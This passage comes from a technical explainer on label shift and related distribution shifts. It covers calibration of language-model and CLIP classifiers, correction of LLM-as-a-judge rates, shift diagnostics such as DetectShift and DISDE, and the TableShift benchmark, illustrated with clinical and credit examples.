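The true class shares are harder to estimate. Estimates from BBSE and expectation-maximisation were so unstable that using them gave worse results than no correction, so the method assumes equal shares. A team can instead estimate the shares by labelling a random sample of its own inputs. If 80% of the inputs are positive, a sample of 200 gives an estimate with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points.

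### Estimating the bias from a batch

An empty input can also be misleading when the task compares two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model leans towards "yes" because they match. Dividing by the model's output for this input then adds a new bias.

Batch calibration instead averages the model's scores for each answer over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs, then subtracts that average from the answer's score on each input. About ten inputs were enough for good results. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 language tasks using two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, with one example per class in the prompt. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

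| Correction | Small model, all tasks | Small model, question and answer | Large model, all tasks | Large model, question and answer | Large model, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 81.2 | 75.2 | 64.7 | 73.2 |
| Contextual calibration | 62.4 | 56.9 | 77.8 | 69.7 | 72.4 |
| Batch calibration | 74.4 | 82.5 | 81.1 | 87.9 | 70.4 |

Batch calibration has the best average results, but it lowered the large model's accuracy on one set of paraphrases, possibly because it also favours evenly spread answers. *Beyond Prompting* (2022) makes this point about an earlier method of the same kind, which penalises any answer the model gives to many inputs, even if it is correct for all of them.

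A model's average probabilities over a batch reflect both its bias and the true class shares, so dividing by them can distort correct predictions. Suppose a model has no bias and 80% of the reviews in a batch are positive, so its average probability for "positive" is 0.8. If we divide each class's probability by that class's average and rescale the results to sum to 1, a correct probability of 75% for "positive" becomes 43%.

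With some labelled data, a team can choose how much of the average to subtract. On the small model, this raised accuracy on the paraphrases from 68.6% to 74.3%, but the gain over all 13 tasks was only one percentage point. With two classes, changing the strength of the correction moves the threshold, so the team is using the labels to choose a threshold.

### Image classifiers without training examples

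CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, can classify pictures in a similar way. A team writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a deer", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled pictures. Some captions score higher than others on almost any picture, partly because of their wording.

Batch calibration raised CLIP's accuracy by about 12% on average across three tasks (house numbers, satellite images and computer-generated scenes). Zhou and colleagues chose tasks where an earlier method of adapting CLIP had brought large gains, so a typical task may benefit less.

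When the class shares are known and uneven, *OTTER* (2024) uses optimal transport to make the predictions match those shares. Optimal transport is a method for pairing two distributions at the lowest total cost. Suppose 90% of the pictures from a wildlife camera show deer and the rest show foxes. With two classes and costs based on the model's log-probabilities, OTTER ranks the pictures by how strongly the model favours deer over foxes and labels the top 90% as deer. This works well for thousands of pictures, but a batch of ten may contain only seven deer, and the method would still label nine pictures as deer.

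If the class shares are unknown, a team can estimate them as pictures arrive. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) does this for CLIP. Its method keeps updating a weight for each class and uses the weights to adjust the next predictions. These weights are meant to make up for the difference between CLIP's training data and the incoming pictures. Nobody has counted the classes in CLIP's training data, so its p(y) is also uncertain.

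### How large the biases are in recent models

In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Two, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, write text from left to right, and three are diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps. They gave the models prompts with equal or nearly equal numbers of examples from two classes, and varied the answer words. Some pairs fitted the task, such as "positive" and "negative", while others were arbitrary, such as "wet" and "dry".

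With eight examples in alternating order, Llama-3 gave the same answer to at least 80% of inputs for 13 of the 18 word pairs that the researchers could score, and Qwen3.5 did so for 7 of 20. All five models nearly always chose "circle" over "square". On balanced data, a model that always gives one answer is right half the time, the same accuracy as guessing, but counting the answers reveals the problem. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing computer faults from log files, also tracks the share of positive predictions and reports extreme imbalances.

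Even for film reviews with "positive" and "negative" as the answers, Llama-3 labelled 91% of them positive and was right only about half the time. The largest GPT-3 model had exceeded 90% accuracy on reviews from the same collection, so this result is surprisingly poor, and details of the prompt may explain part of it.

Word frequency explained less than the work on GPT-3 suggests. In 14 cases of collapse, one answer word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, and the model settled on the more common word in only seven of them. The model's probabilities before it saw any examples were a better predictor, matching the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 cases.

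Guo and Yuan also tried the corrections on 45 collapsed cases. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Batch calibration balanced the answers in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the scores contained no information about the input once the shift was removed, so no constant correction could restore accuracy. The test inputs were evenly split between the classes, which suits batch calibration.

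Instruction tuning trains a model further to follow requests. LLaDA, a diffusion model, is the only model in this experiment that allows a direct comparison before and after instruction tuning. Both versions collapsed on 14 of the 20 word pairs. One comparison is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that instruction tuning removes the bias.

Larger models and reasoning have helped more. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with options A to D. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, and so on. The table gives the percentage-point gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. "With reasoning" means the prompt asked the model to think step by step. Parameter counts are in brackets where known.

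| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | With reasoning, no examples | With reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
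| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model does by far the worst, but larger models don't always do better. DeepSeek-V4 still has a gap of about 8 points when it answers directly, and the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters does worse than the one with 32 billion. Reasoning usually narrows the gap, although examples widen it again for GPT-5.2.

Even with reasoning, some models still had large gaps in other languages. The gap was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages. Each of the other languages had only 1,425 questions, so gaps of one or two points could be due to chance.

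Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length before they answer are almost free of this bias. Their evidence for multiple-choice questions comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with. Long reasoning also takes much more computation than adding a constant to each answer's score, so such a correction can still be worthwhile when a team has millions of texts to classify.

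### Correcting rates from language-model judges

Often people need only the rate of a label, not the individual labels. A hospital might have a language model read patients' comments and report what share of them contain a complaint. Developers similarly use language models as judges to measure how often another model's answers are correct.

Suppose the judge flags 90% of real complaints and wrongly flags 30% of other comments. If 20% of comments contain a complaint, it flags 0.9 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 42%, more than twice the true rate. At a true rate of 50% it flags 60%, and at 75% the errors cancel. The judge also shrinks differences between groups. If the true rates in two groups are 20% and 50%, the measured difference is 18 points instead of 30.

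Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the reported rate p̂ with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical tests in 1978:

corrected rate = (p̂ + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction is the two-class case of inverting the confusion matrix. In the example, it corrects 42% to (0.42 − 0.3)/0.6 = 20%. To measure sensitivity and specificity, people label a sample that the judge has also labelled.

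### The confidence interval

The corrected rate is uncertain because both the main data and the checked sample are limited. If θ is the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, its variance is approximately

[ p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of comments that only the judge has labelled, and the checked sample contains m₁ real complaints and m₀ other comments. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that improve the interval when samples are small.

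Suppose the judge flags 60% of 1,000 comments, and the checked sample contains 100 comments of each kind. The corrected rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. An interval that ignores the judge's errors would be 57% to 63%, which excludes the true rate. Running the judge on a million comments would only narrow the corrected interval to 41% to 59%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the checked sample.

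Checking more comments of one kind than the other can help. When the true rate is 20%, most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms, so the allocation rule of Lee and colleagues gives about 141 comments without a complaint and 59 with one, instead of 100 of each. With unlimited judge labels, this reduces the margin of error from about 12 to 10 percentage points.

In a test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, the intervals contained the true win rates of six chatbots in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish chatbots of similar quality.

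People's labels may even be more useful without the judge. In the example with a true rate of 50%, labelling 200 random comments and counting the complaints gives a margin of error of 7 points, compared with 9 for the judge with unlimited data. Lee and colleagues derive when a judge is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when the true rate is 50%, and about 93% when it is 10%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another collection of chatbot answers, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

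### When the checked sample differs from the data of interest

The formula still works if complaints are more common in the checked sample than in the new comments, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Some other corrections fail in this case. The basic form of prediction-powered inference subtracts the flagged rate from the true rate in the checked sample and adds the difference to the new flagged rate. If half of the checked comments contain complaints, the judge flags 60% of the checked comments, so the difference is −10 percentage points. If 20% of the new comments contain complaints, the judge flags 42% of the new comments, and the corrected estimate is 32% instead of 20%.

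The Rogan–Gladen formula fails when the judge's error rates change. Suppose the judge's specificity falls from 70% to 60% because the new comments contain more sarcasm. At a true rate of 50%, the judge now flags 65% of comments, and the formula with the old specificity gives 58%. The extra false alarms add 5 points to the flagged rate, and dividing by 0.6 raises the error to more than 8 points. For a poor judge, the divisor is close to zero, which magnifies errors as it did for the weak screening test.

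*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go when comparing two models. Fiedler used Mistral Large to judge answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to exam questions with known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
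| Judge's counts, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the formula gave an estimate 33 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen when it used the same judge error rates for both, and the interval for the difference was far from zero. The formula divides by the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring the error rates separately for each model corrected the overconfidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

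PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference that relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. In biology, it got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size. It needs a separate checked sample for each model, with a share of correct answers similar to that in the data of interest. Drawing the sample at random from those data ensures this, and also means that the judge makes the same kinds of error in both.

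Fiedler recommends reporting each model's divisor and the difference between the two divisors, with intervals. A clear difference, as in biology, rules out using shared error rates, but the lack of a clear difference doesn't make it safe to use them. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet applying the same correction to both models still showed a clear advantage for Qwen when there was practically none.

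## When output-side shift is the main cause of failure

A deployed model whose error rates have changed needs a different remedy from one that receives more cases of a particular class, such as complaints, than before. A team therefore has to find out what has changed before it corrects anything. The earliest evidence is usually a change in the model's predictions, which the team can see without any labels.

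### Changes in a model's predictions

Lipton and colleagues turn this evidence into a statistical test. Their method runs the model on held-out source inputs and on target inputs, then uses a two-sample test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to check whether both sets of outputs could come from the same distribution. Under the three conditions that BBSE requires, the predictions have the same distribution in both domains exactly when the labels do, so a significant difference is evidence of label shift.

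Comparing predictions is easier than comparing inputs, because a prediction is a single number while an image has hundreds of pixels. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues removed half of the source images of one digit. Their test, which compared predictions, detected the change more often than a leading test that compared images. It improved when they trained the classifier for longer, and it nearly matched a test that used the labels.

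The test does not check whether p(x|y) has stayed the same. A fixed model's predictions change only if p(x) changes, but covariate shift changes p(x) too. At the clinic, an outbreak can raise the share of coughing patients by the same amount as an influx of smokers, and a model that uses only coughs makes the same predictions in both cases. The test also misses the new filing rule for bronchitis, because the rule leaves the inputs unchanged.

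A team can partly check the label shift assumption without target labels. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source examples by the estimated class weights and comparing their inputs with the target inputs. If label shift explains the change, the two samples should match, apart from sampling error. The check is useless if coughing is the only input, because every share of coughing patients between 10% and 90% is consistent with some prevalence of pneumonia. It becomes informative if the clinic also records fever, since an outbreak should raise the share of feverish patients by a predictable amount and smoking should hardly affect it.

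A few labels can settle the question faster. If the clinic tests 20 coughing patients for pneumonia, about ten will have it if the cause is an outbreak, but only about two if the cause is smoking. A clinic that treats six or more cases as a sign of an outbreak will miss about 2% of real outbreaks and raise a false alarm about 0.5% of the time when the cause is smoking. Labelled cases also show whether the model's sensitivity, specificity or AUC has fallen. Label shift changes none of these, so a clear fall means something else has changed as well.

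With enough data, the test will detect even shifts that are too small to matter. For systems whose class shares change only occasionally, Lipton and colleagues propose correcting the model only after the test detects a shift, because an unnecessary correction can make the model worse.

### Separate tests for each distribution

With labelled target data, a team can test each distribution separately. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, present a method called DetectShift that does this for p(x), p(y), p(x|y), p(y|x) and the joint distribution p(x, y). It measures each change by a Kullback–Leibler divergence D, and the total splits in two ways:

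D(x, y) = D(x) + D(y|x) = D(y) + D(x|y)

Here D(y|x) is the change in p(y|x), averaged over the target inputs, and D(x|y) is the change in p(x|y), averaged over the target labels.

DetectShift estimates the divergences for x, y and the pair (x, y) by training classifiers to tell source examples from target examples. The better the classifiers do this, the larger the divergence. DetectShift then subtracts the divergence for x or for y from that of the pair to get the two conditional divergences.

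Each test compares the estimate with values that could arise by chance. DetectShift tests p(x), p(y) and p(x, y) by repeatedly shuffling the tags that mark examples as source or target. It tests p(x|y) by shuffling the tags only within each class. It tests p(y|x) by replacing the real target labels with labels drawn from a model of p(y|x), so this test controls the false alarm rate only if that model is accurate.

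The test for p(x) needs only unlabelled target inputs, and the test for p(y) needs only target outputs, which don't have to be paired with inputs. The other three tests need labelled pairs.

The table applies the formula to three changes at the clinic, using the true probabilities. Each entry is a share of the total change. The first two rows add up to 100%, and so do the last two.

| What has changed | Outbreak (label shift) | New filing rule (posterior drift) | More smokers (covariate shift) |
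|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | 16% | 0% | 100% |
| Correct output for a given input | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| Label distribution | 100% | 81% | 7% |
| Appearance of each class | 0% | 19% | 93% |

The outbreak and the new filing rule both change p(y) and p(y|x) a great deal, so a team cannot use a large change in either distribution to distinguish label shift from posterior drift. The distributions that stay the same are more informative, because an unchanged p(x|y) points to label shift and an unchanged p(x) points to posterior drift.

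Maia Polo and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with two image collections and a set of product reviews. They split each into source and target sets that differed only in class shares. Unless the shift was small, DetectShift detected changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y|x), but not in p(x|y).

Another experiment changed the inputs by drawing up to half of the target digits from a second collection with a different look. DetectShift detected clear changes in p(x) and p(x|y) but not in p(y) or p(y|x). Weighting the source images to resemble the target inputs made a simple classifier more accurate, as expected under covariate shift. Each test sample contained only about 300 images, so a small change in p(y|x) could have gone undetected.

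### Splitting a drop in performance

A large change in a distribution may do little harm to a model, and a small one may do a lot. DISDE, a method by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, therefore splits the rise in a model's error instead. It has three steps:

1. Start with the model's error on the source data. Change the mix of inputs to a shared one that gives most weight to inputs common in both domains, but keep the source error rate for each kind of input.
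2. Keep the shared mix, and replace each of these error rates with its value in the target domain.
3. Change the shared mix to the target mix.

The change in error at step 2 comes from the shift in p(y|x), and the changes at steps 1 and 3 come from the shift in p(x). Step 2 requires labelled target examples.

Suppose the clinic's model always predicts the more likely class, which before the outbreak is "no pneumonia" for every patient. The model is wrong about 1% of patients before the outbreak and 10% during it. In the shared mix, 13.6% of patients cough, and step 2 raises the error from 1.23% to 7.87%. DISDE therefore attributes 6.6 points of the 9-point increase to p(y|x) and 2.4 to p(x), although the only real change is that pneumonia has become more common. The method has no separate category for label shift, so attributing errors to p(y|x) does not rule it out.

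### TableShift

The broadest evidence for the role of the label distribution comes from tabular data, such as medical records and survey answers. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health care, finance, education and public policy. In each task, the source and target are different groups, such as pupils at different schools or patients with different kinds of insurance.

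Gardner and colleagues report that source accuracy and the change in the label distribution together explain 99% of the variance in target accuracy. They measured the change in the label distribution as the squared difference between the shares of positive cases in the source and target data. This measure alone had a correlation of about 0.7 with the drop in accuracy.

The figure of 99% is probably too high. In the published accuracies of XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, source accuracy alone explains about 58% of the variance in target accuracy across the 15 tasks. Adding the change in class shares raises this to about 77%. A regression without an intercept, which measures variation from zero instead of from the mean, gives 99%, so the published figure may have come from one. Class shares clearly matter, but other causes could account for more of the variance than the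 published figure suggests.

Part of the link is arithmetic, because a model that always answers "no" becomes less accurate when positive cases become more common. In the task of predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 1.2% of source cases and 7.5% of target cases are positive, so always answering "no" is right in 98.8% of source cases and 92.5% of target cases. Eleven of the 12 methods tested on this task had these accuracies, to the nearest tenth of a point. All 12 methods for predicting lead exposure in children also matched the accuracy of always answering "no", as did 11 of 17 for deaths in hospital and 8 of 12 for missed payments on home loans. These models probably gave nearly everyone the same answer.

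For other tasks, the change in class shares is too small to explain the drop. Label shift leaves the accuracy within each class unchanged, which limits how far overall accuracy can fall. In a task that involves predicting whether pupils will answer their next question correctly, 69.5% of source cases are positive and XGBoost classifies 93.0% of source cases correctly. Even if all its errors are on negative cases, it gets 77% of those right. When the share of negative cases rises to 56.3%, its accuracy should therefore still be at least 87.1%. The table shows the same calculation for the four tasks that Gardner and colleagues single out for their large label shifts. All figures are percentages.

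| Task | Positive cases, source and target | XGBoost accuracy, source and target | Lowest target accuracy under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' next answers | 69.5, 43.7 | 93.0, 59.1 | 87.1 |
| Missed payments on home loans | 25.5, 56.9 | 74.5, 43.1 | 43.1 |
| Public health insurance | 22.4, 63.6 | 80.5, 66.1 | 44.6 |
| Colleges with low completion rates | 12.7, 31.1 | 94.2, 83.0 | 85.8 |

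The task about pupils has the largest drop in the benchmark, at 34 points, and label shift can account for at most 6 of those points. The drop for colleges is also slightly larger than label shift can explain. Label shift could explain the drops for home loans and health insurance, but that does not prove that it caused them.

Two of the 19 methods were meant to protect models against label shift by preparing them for unfavourable class shares, but neither closed the gap. They received no target data, and the researchers chose the settings for every method by source accuracy, which can favour models that do poorly on rare classes. On the health insurance task, one of the two scored 77.6% on the source and 36.4% on the target, exactly what a model would score by always answering "no".

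TableShift did not test prior correction with class shares estimated from target inputs, a method that often helped in RLSbench. The failure of the two methods in TableShift is therefore not evidence against this form of prior correction.

Gardner and colleagues also found no clear link between the drop in accuracy and changes in p(y|x), but their measure could not have detected one. It compares a network's internal representations of source and target inputs without using target labels, so it would miss a new labelling rule. Its correlation with their measure of covariate shift was 0.99, which suggests that both mostly reflect changes in the inputs. Gardner and colleagues caution that such measures cannot show what causes a drop.

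The benchmark also cannot show how often deployed models fail, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks in which well-tuned standard models lost accuracy. When there were several plausible ways to divide the data into source and target, they looked for the one with the largest drop.

### Changes between places

Other work on tabular data attributes failure to changes in p(y|x), which Jiashuo Liu and others found to be the prevalent pattern of shift in their 2023 benchmark, WhyShift. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) describes WhyShift as using five data sets with differences between places and periods. Of the 22 methods evaluated, those designed for robustness did not consistently improve performance in the target domain.

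In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended this line of work to 7,650 shifts. They used US census data for three tasks: predicting whether people earn at least $50,000, whether they have changed address and whether they have public health insurance. For each task, they trained models on one of 51 regions, nearly all of them states, and tested them on each of the other 50. They then used DISDE to split the drops in performance.

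Zeng and colleagues attribute the prevalence of p(y|x) changes to missing variables. Two people may have the same age, income and job, but only one may qualify for public insurance because their states have different rules. If the data do not include the rules, p(y|x) differs from state to state.

They also tested how much a few target labels help. They used a language model to turn each person's record into a vector and trained a small neural network to make predictions from these vectors. On the insurance task, training the network further on 32 labelled target examples improved its performance by 1.2 percentage points on average. For the 500 pairs of regions with the strongest p(y|x) shift, as measured by DISDE, the gain was 5.4 points. But the 32 labels also carry information about class shares, so label shift could produce a similar pattern.

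### How both findings can hold

TableShift and the work on p(y|x) divide up the changes differently. TableShift relates accuracy to the change in p(y). DISDE splits a drop in performance between changes in p(x) and changes in p(y|x), and would attribute most of the harm from the clinic's outbreak to p(y|x). A single case of label shift can therefore support the findings of both TableShift and the work on p(y|x).

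A change in p(y|x) can also cause the change in p(y). In TableShift's health insurance task, the source and target differ in disability status, and disability can qualify a person for public insurance in the United States. A model trained only on people without a disability cannot learn this, so it predicts insurance for far fewer disabled people with otherwise similar records than actually have it. The same missing variable raises the share of positive cases from 22.4% in the source to 63.6% in the target.

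Accuracy would depend on class shares in this case too, whatever had changed them. For example, a model that answers "no" too often loses accuracy whenever positive cases become more common. The correlation in TableShift therefore shows that class shares predict a drop, but not that label shift in the strict sense caused it. Establishing the cause requires a comparison of p(x|y) in the two domains, which neither the correlation nor DISDE involves.

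The distinction affects the remedy. Under label shift, a few class weights correct the probabilities for every input. If disability has changed the labelling rule, its effect may differ between people with high and low incomes, and a single correction would then be too strong for some and too weak for others. Correcting for the new class shares might still raise overall accuracy, so an improvement does not prove that the shift was label shift.

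### Evidence from systems in use

Maia Polo and colleagues applied DetectShift to the credit records of a million Brazilians, sampling 20,000 people at random for each month from August 2019 to May 2020. The label was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months. p(x) and p(x|y) shifted steadily from the start. The researchers expected this because people's use of credit follows the economy.

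From February 2020, when the three-month labels began to cover the pandemic, changes in p(y) and p(y|x) made up a larger share of the total. Maia Polo and colleagues suspect that this was because banks introduced relief measures, such as longer payment periods and lower interest rates. If so, borrowers with the same financial record now carried a different risk. Someone who looked only at the rate of late payments could have mistaken this for label shift. The study measured changes in the data but did not report how much they harmed a credit model.

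Sepsis alerts are another case in which more than prevalence changed. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a commercial alert system that had begun to raise too many false alarms. Finlayson and others reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Many patients without sepsis now had a fever because of COVID-19, so p(x|y) had changed for the negative class. Updating the sepsis rate assumed by the system would not have removed this error.

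The same product had already performed poorly at that hospital before the pandemic. Wong and others found an AUC of 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. A difference in prevalence alone cannot explain this gap.

TableShift's sepsis task is closer to a pure change in class proportions. Its source data come from the first 47 hours of intensive care and its target data from later hours, when sepsis was about six times as common. When Gardner and colleagues divided the same records by hospital instead, they found no drop in accuracy. That is weak evidence that the models work equally well in both hospitals, because a model that almost always predicts "no sepsis" loses accuracy only if sepsis becomes more common.

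In medical imaging, the clearest results on prevalence come from artificial shifts, such as the resampled retina photographs. A real move from a specialist clinic to a screening programme would lower prevalence and probably bring in milder cases, which look different on a scan.

Helli and colleagues point out that fraudsters adapt to the models meant to catch them. If they succeed in making fraudulent payments look like honest ones, p(x|y) changes even if fraud is no more common. BBSE would then underestimate the fraud rate, as it did with the milder variant of the disease.

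A wildlife camera at a new site usually records a different mix of species against a different background and in different light. Prior correction can account for the new mix of species, but not for the model's failure to recognise a deer in front of unfamiliar trees.

Corrupted photographs are a clear case of input-side shift. Adding blur or noise to a balanced test set doesn't change its labels or class shares, so the entire loss of accuracy comes from the changed images. Tuning the first block of layers worked best on such images, which fits this explanation. Zeng and colleagues argue that changes in p(x) are common in computer vision generally, because people label images consistently.

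### Conditions that favour each kind of shift

Label shift is most plausible when the label causes the input, as a disease or a species does, and when each class looks the same as before but occurs at a different rate. Outbreaks, seasons and artificially balanced training data can all change these rates. Label shift does the most harm when many inputs are ambiguous, because the prediction then depends heavily on how common each class is. A model that can separate the classes almost perfectly, as with legible digits, loses little accuracy even if the rates change a lot.

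Posterior drift is likely when the label records a decision or depends on circumstances missing from the inputs. For example, new diagnostic criteria, different insurance rules or relief for borrowers can change the label for the same inputs. Tabular data are especially prone to this drift because a table contains only the variables that somebody chose to record.

Covariate shift is likely when a new group of people arrives or image quality falls, if the labelling rule stays the same and the inputs contain everything the rule depends on.

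The appearance of each class is likely to change when opponents adapt, a disease changes its symptoms or a camera moves, and the class shares often change too. Gardner and colleagues consider an unknown mixture of shifts the normal case in practice. A team that expects such a mixture can label a random sample of target cases and compare the model's error rates within each class to those on source data. New class weights are a reasonable first correction if the rates are similar. If they clearly differ, the team also needs the labels to retrain the model.
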